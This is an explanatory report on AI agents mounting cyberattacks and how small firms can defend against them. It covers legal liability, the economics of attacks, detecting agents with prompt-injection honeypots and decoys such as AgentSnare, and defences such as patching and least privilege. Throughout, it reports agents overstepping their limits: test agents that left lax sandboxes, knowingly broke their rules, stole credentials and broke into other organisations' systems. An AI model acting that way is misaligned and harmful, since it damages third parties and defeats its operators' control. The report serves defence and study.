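A small firm need not change its list of weaknesses to fix when it adds attacks that nobody asked an AI agent to carry out to its threat model, because these agents use many of the same openings as criminals. But the firm should expect a different aftermath. An agent looking for a piece of text may copy private messages or delete an account without asking for money, so the firm may not learn that anything has happened.

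### Deterrence and responsibility

The threat of prison does not deter an agent, but it can still deter the person who directs one. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order directing the US attorney general to prioritize cases in which people use AI to break into or damage computers. However, agents could also make prosecution less likely. Mittelsteadt and colleagues warn that many simultaneous attacks could strain law enforcement's already limited capacity.

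When an agent attacks without being told to, deterrence has to work on the company or person that runs it. US hacking law makes this difficult because it depends on human intent. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) noted in *AI Gone Rogue*, an August analysis for the law firm Ballard Spahr, that no court had decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion.

The lawyers see one possible way to prosecute a company, under a provision on recklessness. A prosecutor could argue that the company recklessly ignored a known risk when it told a capable model to exploit software, switched off the model's safeguards and left it some connection to the internet. But the provision applies when someone intentionally accesses a computer without permission and recklessly causes damage as a result. The company could reply that it never intended its agents to enter anyone else's computer.

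Two earlier cases only partly help the prosecution. A US appeals court upheld Robert Morris's conviction although his 1988 worm spread without further direction from him. In a 2021 case against Porsche, a court found that the plaintiff had adequately alleged intent when the company sent a software update that caused unintended damage. In both cases, someone deliberately sent software to other people's machines. OpenAI had tried to isolate its agents, so a court might see its role differently.

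Cohen and colleagues also suggest that victims could sue for damages. They advise companies to record each decision to reduce safeguards, along with the risk assessment behind it. Such records could help a company defend itself against a charge of recklessness. Fifteen state attorneys general have already asked OpenAI for more details of the Hugging Face incident, and Alabama's attorney general has issued a subpoena.

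Until courts settle these questions, a small firm cannot count on the law to discourage an attack that nobody asked an agent to carry out, or to help it recover its losses. It can at least assume that large AI companies have reputations and money to protect, but not everyone who runs an agent does.

### Old techniques and new attackers

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI advised organisations to stop assuming that sophisticated attacks need continuous human direction, proceed in a straight line, or are restrained by human limits on attention and coordination. Agents can build on one another's progress and combine weaknesses that look harmless separately. If the bicycle firm scores each weakness separately, it might rate its camera recorder as unimportant and the saved office login as a minor lapse. Its threat model would then omit the route to the supplier contracts that the two together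 give an intruder.

Others see much less that is new. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the attacks it had seen in late 2026 used no new methods. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes an attacker who used about a dozen agents to write malicious software and test it against security products. The agents produced nearly 80 modules and more than 70 ways of avoiding detection, but Sophos wrote that the tradecraft "wasn't new".

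These views are mostly compatible because they describe different parts of an attack. The sceptics discuss the techniques, and OpenAI mainly discusses the human work needed to combine them. OpenAI itself writes that groups of attacking agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions". Anthropic's data supports both views. All 13,873 actions that Guru and colleagues recorded fitted existing categories in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, but none covered an AI that chooses and connects those actions by itself.

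*Anthropic’s AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025), from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, summarises a similar position from Lohn, who works there. Lohn thinks the deeper threat is adaptive attackers working at large scale, who put pressure on layered defences even without new tools.

The two sides would disagree if the sceptics meant that agents can only repeat what people have already done. The Hugging Face agents found and used zero-days, and Astra found new flaws in a browser, so agents can discover weaknesses that nobody had reported. The methods for exploiting such weaknesses may still be familiar. OpenAI's broader claim also rests heavily on one incident, in which hundreds of agents used a large company's computing power and an unreleased model trained for persistence. Most criminals lack those resources, although the PaperCut attacker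 also ran hundreds of agents.

For a small firm, OpenAI's conclusion mainly means that old weaknesses are more urgent to fix. The firm should still fix open databases and factory-set passwords first, but it can no longer assume that only a crude script will find them.

### What still limits agents

Running an agent is cheap but not free. At $5 an attempt, attacking two billion internet users one by one would cost $10 billion. The choice of model also affects which victims are worth attacking. If a successful attack yields $2,000, a long attempt with Claude Opus 4.6, which costs $85, is profitable on average only if its chance of success is above 4.25 per cent. An attempt of the same length with DeepSeek V4-Pro costs $1.19 and needs a chance of only about 0.06 per cent, though the weaker model will succeed less often.

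Monitoring by AI companies can make attacks harder. Anthropic says it blocks some prohibited requests as they arrive and bans accounts it catches, so an attacker may lose access in the middle of a campaign. Many attackers avoid this by using models with weaker controls. The Center for AI Safety cites a Bloomberg report in which Taiwanese researchers found that Chinese state-sponsored groups mostly used DeepSeek because it was cheap and refused fewer harmful requests. AI had more than doubled the number of attacks the groups could launch. Some also used Claude Code and ChatGPT successfully, so monitoring does not stop everyone who chooses a commercial model.

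Errors reduce the chance of success and add to the cost, because someone may have to check the results. Ten minutes of a professional's time at $60 an hour costs $10, twice as much as a $5 attempt. This limit may be weakening. Mittelsteadt and colleagues note that in 2025, false AI-generated reports flooded programmes that pay people to find flaws. But by 2026, the developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, were receiving more reports of real flaws than before AI. People choose which of those reports to submit, so this is only indirect evidence about agents working alone on a live network.

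Breaking in also does not produce money by itself. Herley explains in a later article that banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves need "money mules", who receive the stolen money and forward it in a form that banks cannot recover. Each mule is useful only once or twice. Hijacked computers in developed countries once sold by the thousand for 10 to 18 cents each. If an attacker can collect only a tenth of the small firm's $2,000, the expected gain falls from $100 to $10, and the $50 attack loses money again.

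Extortion avoids some of these problems, and CivAI argues that AI also helps criminals profit from the information they steal. An agent can pick out the customer records or contracts that a firm would pay most to keep private. A spy who wants the files themselves, or a state that wants to shut down a water system, doesn't need to turn access into money.

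## How can defenders tell that an attacker is an AI agent?

Victims can often tell from their own records that an attacker is a machine, but they can rarely tell that it is an AI agent. The strongest identifications so far have come from the companies that run the models and from files that attackers left unprotected.

### Three claims about AI involvement

Reports of "AI attacks" often mix up three claims: that AI wrote the attacker's tools, that AI advised a person, and that AI chose the steps of the attack. Each claim needs different evidence, and only the last describes an autonomous attacker.

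A tool's code can be enough to show that AI wrote it. Language models tend to fill programs with explanatory comments, which criminals rarely bother to write. In the JADEPUFFER extortion attack, comments in the recovered programs explained why some databases came first. *Hunting for Agentic Attack Artifacts* (Trent, 2026) counts such comments among the signs that an autonomous agent ran an operation. But comments alone don't show this, because anyone can ask a chatbot for a program and run it by hand. Sysdig recorded the JADEPUFFER agent correcting a failed step within 31 seconds, which is better evidence that a model was making decisions.

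When an AI only advises a human attacker, its advice leaves almost no trace on the victim's systems because the person carries out the attack. To confirm the AI's role, an investigator needs a record of the conversation from either the AI company or the attacker's computer.

The best evidence that AI chose the steps of an attack is a transcript in which a model reads a result and picks the next action with no person in between. Without such a transcript, investigators have to infer this from the attacker's behaviour. They look for an attacker that responds sensibly to something no script's author could have foreseen, and does so faster than a person could. They need to see both speed and flexibility because scripts are also fast and people are also flexible.

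### Where the evidence comes from

An AI company can read what its customers ask a model to do, so its account records are the most direct evidence for all three claims. But it has records only for its own models, and nobody has them for an open-weight model running on a private computer. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers misuse of Google's Gemini and of other companies' tools, for which Google must rely on other evidence. Requests may also become less revealing. Anthropic found that the techniques people asked for distinguished its highest-risk users, but it expects the software that attackers build around a model to matter more in future. Much of that software runs where the AI company cannot see it.

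Data exposed on attackers' own servers can fill some of this gap. ARTEX, the attack program in the FBI's warnings, originally left its control panel open to the internet by default, often with a default password. McCarthy and Ramati (2026) report in *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* that many operators never fixed this. Their employer, the security company Wiz, could follow one attack from both the attacker's and the victim's side because the operator's logs had leaked. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr et al., 2026) describes a similar case in which Unit 42 learned from exposed session logs that an attacker's agent ran on DeepSeek.

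Such files can show exactly what an agent did, but they come from careless attackers, who may not be typical. An exposed control panel is weaker evidence than a log, because it shows only that someone installed the program. The program's name does not identify the attacker. ARTEX has hundreds of modified copies, and McCarthy and Ramati warn against treating its unrelated users as one group.

The evidence most defenders have is the victim's logs. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) reports that attackers' agents have used standard tools but left distinct traces. In one campaign that Wiz tracked in October and November 2026, the agents tried stolen keys, sign-up pages and open storage at more than a dozen organisations. They numbered their tasks and put words such as "pentest" in the names of things they created, which helped Wiz link the victims to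 the same campaign. The attacker also changed internet address for almost every request, using more than 220 addresses against one target, so a victim who counted addresses would have seen what looked like hundreds of visitors.

But labels are easy to fake. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Are Posing as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek to Target Credentials* (2026) describes automated scanners that pretend to be those companies' web crawlers while looking for leaked passwords and keys. An attacker's methods seldom show whether it is an AI agent, because agents mostly do what human attackers already do, only faster (Sabin, *Rogue AI agents expose internet's frail foundation*, 2026).

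Some agents also leave public traces on other people's websites. Transluce studied such traces in the records of urlquery, a service for checking suspicious web addresses. Cable and colleagues are fairly confident about activity from March 2026 onwards but less sure about simpler requests from November 2025. Anyone can check these public records, but they don't include private requests or what the agents did elsewhere.

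### Honeypots that look for agents

Nobody has a legitimate reason to use a honeypot, so almost every visit is a scan or an attack. It is harder to tell which visitors are AI agents.

In late 2024, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, used decoy servers at ten internet addresses in an early attempt to detect AI agents (Reworr and Volkov, *LLM Agent Honeypot*, 2024). The servers' replies contained instructions addressed to a language model, a technique called prompt injection. An ordinary script cannot understand such text, but an agent may obey it. A curious person might obey it too, so the researchers also measured how quickly the visitor answered. Their own test agents typically took no more than 1.7 seconds, less time than a person needs to read and type. Most ordinary scripts were just as fast, so timing could rule out people but could not by itself identify agents.

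In about three months, the servers recorded 8,130,731 interactions and eight possible agents. One of the eight often took more than ten seconds to respond and was probably a person. By December 2025, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* dashboard showed 16,629,593 interactions and 14 possible agents, three of which had passed both parts of the test.

That is roughly one in a million, the same share that Palisade estimated earlier in *Hunting for AI Hackers*. Palisade warned that its sample was a small part of internet traffic. Another problem is that the ratio counts attempts, not attackers, so a script that guesses passwords all day is counted many thousands of times more often than an agent that visits once. The 14 possible agents were 14 attempts from seven addresses, while the busiest address on the dashboard made 156,368.

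The method also misses agents that ignore the planted instructions, and developers increasingly train models to ignore them. Pasquini and colleagues therefore built decoy services that require the visitor to complete a task, such as writing a short description of a change it wants to make, to obtain what look like valuable keys. Models word these descriptions differently, so software can compare the text with samples from known models. Some of the services also request the name of the model the visitor is using, and agents often provide it.

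With both kinds of evidence, the system picked the right model out of 15 about 90 per cent of the time, compared with about 7 per cent for random guessing. In a separate experiment, it correctly identified in 92 per cent of runs which of four programs was running the model. When the researchers told six models to give a false name, the models' writing still helped to identify them.

These are good results, but every visitor in the tests was an agent, so the 90 per cent figure does not measure how reliably defenders could tell an agent from a person or a script on the open internet. Knowing the model also does not reveal who directed it, though it could help investigators follow one attacker's tools from victim to victim.

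### Decoys that protect real systems

Other researchers use decoys mainly to keep agents away from something valuable. Early versions relied on traps prepared in advance, such as misleading files and fake passwords. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) reported that such traps protected all 11 practice machines. Newer agents seem harder to distract. *AgentSnare* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) set 13 prepared traps around web applications with known flaws, and four models broke in exactly as often as without the traps.

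The AgentSnare system builds its decoy while the agent explores. Hints on the real website lead the agent to an imitation computer. When the agent opens a file that does not exist yet, a small language model writes one that fits what the agent has already seen. Ordinary software then stores the file, so it stays the same if the agent comes back to check.

The team tested AgentSnare on 15 applications against four attacking models: GLM-5.3, MiniMax M3, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. About half of the agents' actions went to the decoy, and 648 of their 724 claims to have completed the task relied on something they found there. With the decoys in place, none of the models broke into a real application. Without decoys, they succeeded in 29 of the 60 combinations of model and application, but Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.3 accounted for 24 of those, so the result is little evidence about the other two. Each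 run ended after 200 actions, whereas the Mythos 5 run in Anthropic's July incidents lasted almost 1,900.

AgentTrap places a decoy page beside the real one, at an address ordinary users have no reason to visit. A language model adapts the page's replies to what the agent does. If the agent persists, the page prompts it for its API key, the credential for accessing its own model. In *AgentTrap*, Wang, Yu and Sun (2026) tested eight agent systems, each with two models and three runs per model. The agents still broke into the real page in 38 of 48 runs, compared with 46 without the decoy. Two systems using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a cheap model, accounted for six of the ten failed runs.

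That is weak protection, but in nine runs the agent handed over its key. A working key is strong evidence that the visitor is an agent, and the company that issued it could probably trace it to a customer.

AgentSnare and AgentTrap both leave the real flaw within reach, so they work only while the agent prefers the decoy. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) instead moves the attacker to an isolated copy of the application. Before any attack, Claude Opus 4.8 reads the application's source code, predicts where an attacker will attack, and plans fake pages and credentials. This costs a little over $2 per application. Ordinary software then monitors each visitor. If a visitor opens a fake page, uses a fake credential or attacks a predicted weak point, that request and all later ones go to the copy.

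| Decoy system | Attacker | Real break-ins without decoys | Real break-ins with decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSnare | Four models | 29 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| AgentTrap | Eight agent systems | 46 of 48 | 38 of 48 |
| Gingerbread House | Claude Opus 4.8 | 26 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Gingerbread House | ARTEX | 20 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Gingerbread House, new tasks | ARTEX | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The rows can't be used to rank the systems, because the applications and attackers differed. AgentSnare's test also counted a break-in if any of three attempts succeeded, while the other two counted single runs. ARTEX's first zero comes from only 31 valid runs out of 40, and Roh and colleagues calculate that it is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11 per cent.

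ARTEX's exploits often still worked, but on the copy, where they succeeded in 14 of the first 40 tasks and 12 of the 20 new ones. In the first set, the software typically moved ARTEX to the copy after six requests and 27 seconds. ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of the 110 valid runs with decoys, which included runs with a more elaborate version of the system. Five of those 30 reports also correctly labelled something else as a decoy. Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs.

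Roh and colleagues did not compare their system with blocking the same visitors, which might have protected the applications just as well. *Optional Traps* (2026) notes that few studies compare decoys with an equally well-protected system that has none. Roh and colleagues also gave each attacker its own connection, so the software never had to work out which requests belonged together, as it would on a busy website. An automated visitor that imitated ordinary browsing was never sent to the copy in 117 runs, but it only followed links and did not log in, search or upload anything.

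These protective decoys do little to show whether an attacker is an AI agent. The Gingerbread House software would also move a person or a script that opened a fake page. Owners want it to do this, but it doesn't help with counting AI agents.

### The unknown share of AI scanning

Nobody can yet say what share of internet scanning comes from AI agents, mainly because agents use ordinary scanners. A packet from ZMap looks the same whether a person, a scheduled job or an agent started the scan, so the recipient cannot tell which by examining the packet.

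Detection is easier when the visitor does more than scan, but even a good test can produce mostly false alarms if agents are rare. Suppose a test recognises 90 per cent of agents and wrongly flags one in 1,000 other visitors. If agents make 1 per cent of a million visits, the test flags 9,000 agents and 990 others, so about nine in ten alarms are correct. If agents make only 0.01 per cent of the visits, it flags 90 agents and about 1,000 others, so only one alarm in 12 is correct. A researcher could correct for this by measuring the test's error rates on live traffic, but that requires knowing which visitors were agents.

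Counting attack programs is simpler, but the totals depend heavily on the method. McCarthy and Ramati cite Censys's count of more than 1,400 exposed ARTEX panels. The Shadowserver Foundation counted about 4,200 attack programs of all kinds, and ARTEX usually made up around 70 per cent, which implies just under 3,000. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports the highest count, 8,427 panels. That figure includes addresses that first appeared both before and after ARTEX's removal from GitHub, while Shadowserver's covers a single day.

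None of these totals measures scanning. Shadowserver's honeypots come closer. They recorded more than 10,000 events in two weeks from addresses that were running such programs. Calculating the agents' share of events would require the number from all addresses over the same period. It would also require evidence that the agents caused those 10,000, since other software may use the same addresses.

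Claims about trends have the same weakness. Palisade found eight possible agents in its first 8.1 million interactions and six in the next 8.5 million. Probably the numbers are too small to show a trend, or newer agents stopped obeying the planted instructions. A real decline is less likely, because the second count covers 2025, the year of the espionage campaign that used Claude.

In November 2026, by contrast, McCarthy and Ramati reported "explosive growth" in successful attacks by agents. Companies had disclosed 20 more related incidents in three weeks, and requests for Wiz's incident investigators had tripled. Those figures show a strain on defenders, but disclosures also rise when investigators learn what to look for, and Wiz sells protection against such attacks. An increase in late 2026 is still likely, because British and US authorities reported one from their own cases at about the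 same time. Its size is unknown, and so is how much of it came from agents rather than people using AI for advice.

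## Which defences work against attackers that search constantly?

Most measures that stop AI agents also stop scripts and people, so an owner can use them without knowing which of these is searching. Constant searching mainly gives the owner less time to act and less room for lapses.

### How long a gap can stay open

Suppose attackers check a host for a certain gap at random moments, at an average rate of *r*, and the gap is open for a time *t*. Divide *t* into *n* short slices. The chance of no check in a given slice is about 1 − *rt*/*n*, so the chance of no check in any slice is about (1 − *rt*/*n*)<sup>*n*</sup>. As the slices get shorter, this approaches e<sup>−*rt*</sup>. The chance that an attacker finds the gap is therefore 1 − e<sup>−*rt*</sup>.

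If the bicycle firm's contractor had left the database open for only two hours, the chance of someone finding it would have been about 8 per cent with one check a day and about 86 per cent with one check an hour. These rates are illustrative. Real checks often come in bursts, and each one looks only for certain weaknesses.

Measurements from decoys show that attackers find new hosts quickly. *Real-time malware defense*, from Amazon Web Services, reports that attackers discover exposed systems within 90 seconds and begin trying to exploit them within three minutes. A decoy at the University of Dhaka received its first attack in under an hour and then about 5,270 a day, according to APNIC's *What we learned from 63,000 attacks in 12 days* (2026). Only 14 of the 63,247 attacks led to an attempt to download malicious software, so most probes do not come close to a break-in.

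The time before a break-in also depends on what is exposed. In tests by Palo Alto Networks that RCPmag (2021) described, attackers took an average of 184 minutes to break into a remote-login service for the first time, but about 41 hours to break into a file-sharing service. *AWS warns internet-exposed AI systems are top target* (Sugue, 2026) reports that the median time for an exploit aimed at AI software to reach a new AWS decoy fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026. If such attempts arrive at random, a system exposed by mistake for two hours would have had about a 7 per cent chance of receiving one in 2024 and a 54 per cent chance in 2026. The chance of a break-in is lower, because the exploit would also have to match the system's particular gap.

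An address that is hard to guess gives only limited protection. A device reveals its IPv6 address whenever it asks a time server for the time, and some people who run such servers scan the addresses they collect. In *Cleaning the NTP Pool* (2026), the median wait before the first scan, among addresses that were scanned, was about 14 or 22 hours, depending on the scanner.

Visitors also often return to the same host. *OllamaDrama* (2026), a study of four decoy AI model servers, found that about two thirds of visiting addresses contacted only one decoy, but in about 66 per cent of visitor-and-decoy pairs, the visitor came to that decoy more than once. A host that has survived one visit may therefore receive another from the same visitor, perhaps with a new exploit.

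### Knowing what is exposed

Owners can only close the exposed services they know about. The bicycle firm did not know that the copied database existed, so an inventory of exposed services would have helped it more than any security product.

The formula can also help an owner decide how often to check the inventory. Suppose the owner looks for new gaps at regular intervals of length *T* and fixes each one immediately. A gap that appears at a random moment then stays open for between 0 and *T*. Averaged over that range, the probability that attackers find it first is 1 − (1 − e<sup>−*rT*</sup>)/(*rT*).

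| How often the owner checks | Gaps found first at one outside check a day | Gaps found first at one outside check an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Every hour | 2% | 37% |
| Every day | 37% | 96% |
| Every week | 86% | 99% |

A yearly audit is nearly useless against short-lived mistakes, though it can still find a server that someone forgot months ago. A directive that CISA (2026) issued in June requires US federal agencies to identify and label all their publicly exposed systems and confirm the list every quarter. CISA has also offered free outside scans to public bodies and infrastructure operators, and says that participants typically reduce their exposure by 40 per cent within a year. That figure has no comparison group, and organisations that ask for scans may be more willing than others to fix what the scans find.

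Inventories go out of date at different speeds. *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites Censys figures showing that exposed AI systems increased by 63 per cent in nine months, while exposed industrial control systems increased by 4 per cent. A firm trying out AI tools needs to check its inventory far more often than one whose equipment seldom changes.

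The next step is to take administration pages off the public internet, so that only staff on a private network can reach them. Ordinary scans then can't find the pages, even if they have weak passwords or unknown software flaws. AWS gives the same advice for AI model servers. But attackers who obtain a login to the private network can still get in. During the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents stole credentials for the company's private network and used them to reach data that outsiders should not have been able to see.

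### Passwords and keys

Multifactor authentication makes a guessed or stolen password much less useful. Microsoft researchers estimated in 2023 that it reduced the risk of an account being compromised by about 99 per cent, and by almost as much when the password had already leaked. Few security measures have such a large measured effect, although accounts that use it may differ from those that don't in other ways, and the study predates most attacks by agents.

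Multi-factor authentication doesn't protect the keys that programs use to log in to other programs, because no person is there to give a second proof of identity. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes an operator who took 53 sets of cloud credentials from decoys in six days and tried to use them within ten seconds of each theft. The credentials were planted fakes that raised an alarm on first use. If they had been real, an employee who noticed the leak a minute later would have been too late to prevent the first login.

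Revoking leaked keys still matters, because attackers find many of them long after they leak and can use them repeatedly. The credentials that OpenAI's agents used to enter Hugging Face were already public when the agents found them. OpenAI also reports that a signing key its agents had stolen from an internal service still worked on 19 July, when agents running on a different model found it and regained administrator access. If OpenAI had known about the theft and replaced the key, the stolen copy would not have worked.

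Owners can limit how long a leaked key works by issuing keys that expire after an hour or so. They can also use software to check code for keys before anyone publishes it. Of these steps, only preventing publication is fast enough to stop attackers who would use a key within ten seconds.

### Fixing known flaws

CISA's June directive requires US agencies to decide which flaws to fix first based on whether the affected system is publicly exposed, whether an attacker can automate the whole exploit, whether the flaw gives control of the system, and whether attackers are already using it. If all four are true, the agency has three days to fix the flaw and must also check whether someone has already broken in, because an update does not remove an intruder.

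These deadlines apply from 7 December 2026, so nobody has measured their effect yet. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that at one large agency, only 1 per cent of flaws would need a fix within three days, while 60 per cent could wait for the next system upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, expects three-day deadlines to be common and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. Organisations generally have been getting slower. They fully fixed 26 per cent of listed flaws in 2025, down from 38 per cent the year before.

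A faster fix helps less when attackers try to exploit the flaw more often. If a host receives an average of one attempt a month that could exploit the flaw, fixing it in three days instead of the median 43 reduces the chance of a successful attack from 76 to 10 per cent. At one attempt a day, a three-day fix still leaves a 95 per cent chance, so the owner should disconnect the service or restrict who can reach it until the fix is in place.

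Patching can't prevent the first use of a zero-day, because no fix exists yet. In November 2026, Amazon reported that AI agents had found a zero-day in medical imaging software in 11 minutes and used it to take control of university servers, according to IBTimes UK's *Root Access in 11 Minutes* (2026). The universities might have avoided the attack by keeping the software off the public internet, if nobody outside needed access to it.

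### Limiting what one account can reach

Some attacks will get through, so it matters how much an intruder can reach from the first stolen account. In an AI-assisted attack on an AWS customer, the intruder found credentials in publicly readable storage and gained administrator access in under ten minutes. OODA Loop's *8-Minute Access* reports that the attack passed through 19 accounts and roles. The intruder could continue each time one of them had permission to act as another. In a statement quoted in Hackread's *Exposed AWS Credentials Lead to AI-Assisted Cloud Breach in 8 Minutes*, AWS blamed misconfigured storage and advised customers to give each account only the permissions it needs.

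The same problem made the Hugging Face attack worse. One credential for a tool that managed access to groups of machines let an agent list about 54 places it could go next. The bicycle firm's equivalent is the office login saved on the warehouse recorder. The recorder needs to send email alerts, so it should have an account that can only send email.

Limits of this kind also give people time to respond, which alerts alone may not. The SANS Internet Storm Center describes automated intruders that used a guessable password to establish lasting access and lock out the real administrators before a person could have reviewed an alert. An AWS decoy recorded a visitor, probably an AI agent, that stole fake credentials, tested them within ten seconds and took 94 actions in 12.7 minutes, or about one every eight seconds. To stop an attacker this fast, software has to suspend the account automatically,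 even if it sometimes suspends an employee's account by mistake.

Most intrusions are slower than the eight-minute case. cloudmagazin (2026) notes that attackers in Mandiant's 2025 investigations went undetected for a median of 14 days, and argues that the eight-minute case was an outlier whose cause the customer could have fixed without AI defences. The 14-day median comes mainly from human attackers, so it is a poor guide to how long defenders will have against agents.

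### Layers that fail separately

OpenAI recommends several overlapping controls for each security goal, because no single one is fully reliable. The controls also have to fail independently. Suppose an attacker must get past a network restriction, a login and an automatic shutdown, and each fails 5 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail with probability 0.05<sup>3</sup>, or 1 in 8,000.

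Now suppose that one administrator account manages all three controls, and that this account is compromised 1 per cent of the time, which disables all of them. Each control still fails 5 per cent of the time overall if it fails independently about 4 per cent of the time when the account is not compromised. But all three now fail together about 1 time in 99, roughly 80 times as often as before.

Managing one of the three existing controls from a separate account would help much more than adding a fourth under the same account, which would barely change that figure. Lohn's result that 25 layers can withstand a million attempts also depends on the layers being independent, and few organisations have 25 layers that share no administrator, supplier or password.

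Even good layers of defence mostly delay an attacker. If an attacker makes 8,000 independent attempts against a defence that fails once in 8,000, the chance of at least one success is about 63 per cent. The controls must therefore also report failed attempts, so that someone can block the attacker or repair a weakened layer before an attempt succeeds.

### Agents that search for the owner

Owners can also use agents to search their own systems continuously. OpenAI advises organisations to have their agents attack their production systems and confirm that important protections still work, since routine changes can combine to open an unintended gap. It gives no results or costs for doing this.

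The best evidence on cost comes from tests. AISI's agent found its five-step route through a cloud platform for less than £150, so a similar search every week would cost under £7,800 a year. A ten-hour run of the cheaper version of ARTEMIS, the system that competed with professionals on a university network, would cost about $180. But even the better version got two of its 11 reports wrong. Paying a professional $60 an hour to spend an hour checking each report would cost $660, more than three times as much as the ten-hour run.

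Agents can also do some of the repairs. In the August 2025 final of a competition run by DARPA, a US military research agency, automated systems found 54 planted flaws and correctly repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted. Their models are now well out of date, so current systems should do better. However, the competition tested repairs to source code, and small firms usually depend on suppliers for such repairs.

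Owners who use an agent to search their own systems have some advantages over attackers. They can give the agent source code, ordinary user accounts and a list of every system, and they can let it run without fear of detection. But their job afterwards is harder, because they must fix every serious gap while an attacker needs only one. Since copies of one model tend to search in similar ways, an owner with a fixed budget may learn more from running two different models than from running the same one twice. Running these searches on a copy of the system, as AISI did, is safer because an agent can damage a live system or stray into someone else's.

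### What makers of products must do

Many owners never change default settings, so a maker can protect thousands of devices by choosing safer ones. Since 29 April 2024, UK law has banned universal default passwords on internet-connected consumer products. Each device must have its own password or let the user set one, and the maker's passwords must not be easy to guess, such as simple sequences. Makers must also publish a contact for reporting flaws and state how long they will provide security updates. The 62 username and password pairs on Mirai's list would almost never work on devices that follow these rules.

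The ban does not change the passwords on devices that people already own, and it does not always cover equipment made only for businesses. The bicycle firm's recorder might be too old or too specialised for the ban to help.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers far more, including most software and connected devices sold in the EU. From 11 December 2027, when its main rules apply, makers will have to supply products with secure default settings and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. They must also inform affected users, which should help owners close exposed services before a fix exists, although warnings help only owners who read them and know which products they run.

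The Act largely exempts open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, so its rules mostly don't apply to some of the AI tools that people put online without a login. The number of exposed AI systems is growing quickly.

### What those who run agents must do

Operators can prevent some attacks by telling an agent exactly which systems it may access. In Anthropic's replays, a direct instruction stopped Opus 4.7 completely, but reminders worked less well on Mythos 5. OpenAI's agents knowingly broke their rules. Written limits therefore need technical backing, such as a network that allows connections only to listed addresses. Vishal Misra, a professor of computing, mostly blamed the test environments for the summer's incidents, saying in an interview for *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) that "the security of those sandboxes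 was extremely lax".

Security agencies in the United States, Britain, Australia and other countries published joint advice on AI agents in May 2026, telling organisations to assess the risks and use layered defences. Bloomberg Law's *Cybersecurity Agencies Worldwide Warn About Agentic AI Risks* (2026) describes the advice as concerned with misuse and breaches of an organisation's own agents. Organisations face no penalties for ignoring it.

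Notifying victims promptly is the other main duty, because they often don't know that anything has happened. By 1 October 2026, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that its agents might have accessed their systems during testing, Sabin reports. The Australian government learned only in September about a breach in June, and Transluce didn't publish the evidence of May and June attacks on public data sites until 23 September. An organisation attacked in late May and notified at the start of October would have waited about four months. Logs are usually kept for 90 days, so the records of what the agent took might already be gone.

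The law does little to help victims with this. EU data protection rules generally require an organisation that holds personal data to report a breach to its regulator within 72 hours of learning about it, so the deadline doesn't apply if the organisation never notices the intrusion. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Neither law clearly requires a company whose agent broke into someone else's system to tell the owner.

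### Is ordinary good practice enough?

Sabin reported for Axios on 3 October 2026 that existing security practices are still relevant. Closing exposed services, replacing leaked credentials, patching known flaws and limiting access make agents' attacks harder. Jack Cable, who worked on Transluce's investigation, said that agents mostly exploit kinds of weakness that defenders have known how to prevent for decades. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reached a similar view about the attacks it saw.

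OpenAI agrees that the fundamentals still matter but warns that agents may find and exploit a single misconfiguration in an otherwise perfect system. The two positions lead to nearly the same recommendations but differ on how much harm an occasional lapse does.

Suppose an organisation has 1,000 systems, each correctly configured 99.9 per cent of the time, which is excellent practice. An attacker with time to check only ten of them, chosen at random, would find a misconfigured one about 1 per cent of the time. Agents that check all 1,000 would find one about 63 per cent of the time. The organisation's practice is the same in both cases, but it was relying on attackers not to check every system.

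The evidence for each view has limits. The attacks that Cable and colleagues examined came from agents that had been given ordinary research tasks and may not have tried very hard. OpenAI's warning rests on a single unusual incident, and OpenAI has some reason to emphasise how capable the agents were, because doing so draws attention away from how poorly it contained them. The zero-day in the medical imaging software is useful separate evidence because it shows outside attackers using agents to find and exploit a flaw that owners could not patch.

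Good security practice would probably have prevented most of the agent attacks that investigators have described. It is less reliable for an organisation that many capable attackers want to break into, or one that must expose complicated software to the public. Such an organisation also needs independent layers of defence, automatic responses and continuous testing, because some attackers will get past the first layer.

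### Who cannot afford good practice

Most of the basic measures require more time than money. The bicycle firm could close its obvious gaps in a morning, but keeping them closed is harder because someone has to look for new exposures every day, read warnings, check permissions and be available when an account shows unusual activity at night. A bank can pay a team to do this, but a twelve-person firm, a village school or a small water utility usually can't.

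Some owners also have equipment they cannot easily fix. Pogorelec reports that the oldest software versions Censys tracks had barely declined. An industrial controller or medical device may work only with an old program, and replacing it may cost far more than a year's security budget. Advice to patch within three days does not help these owners, but they can still disconnect the device from the public internet.

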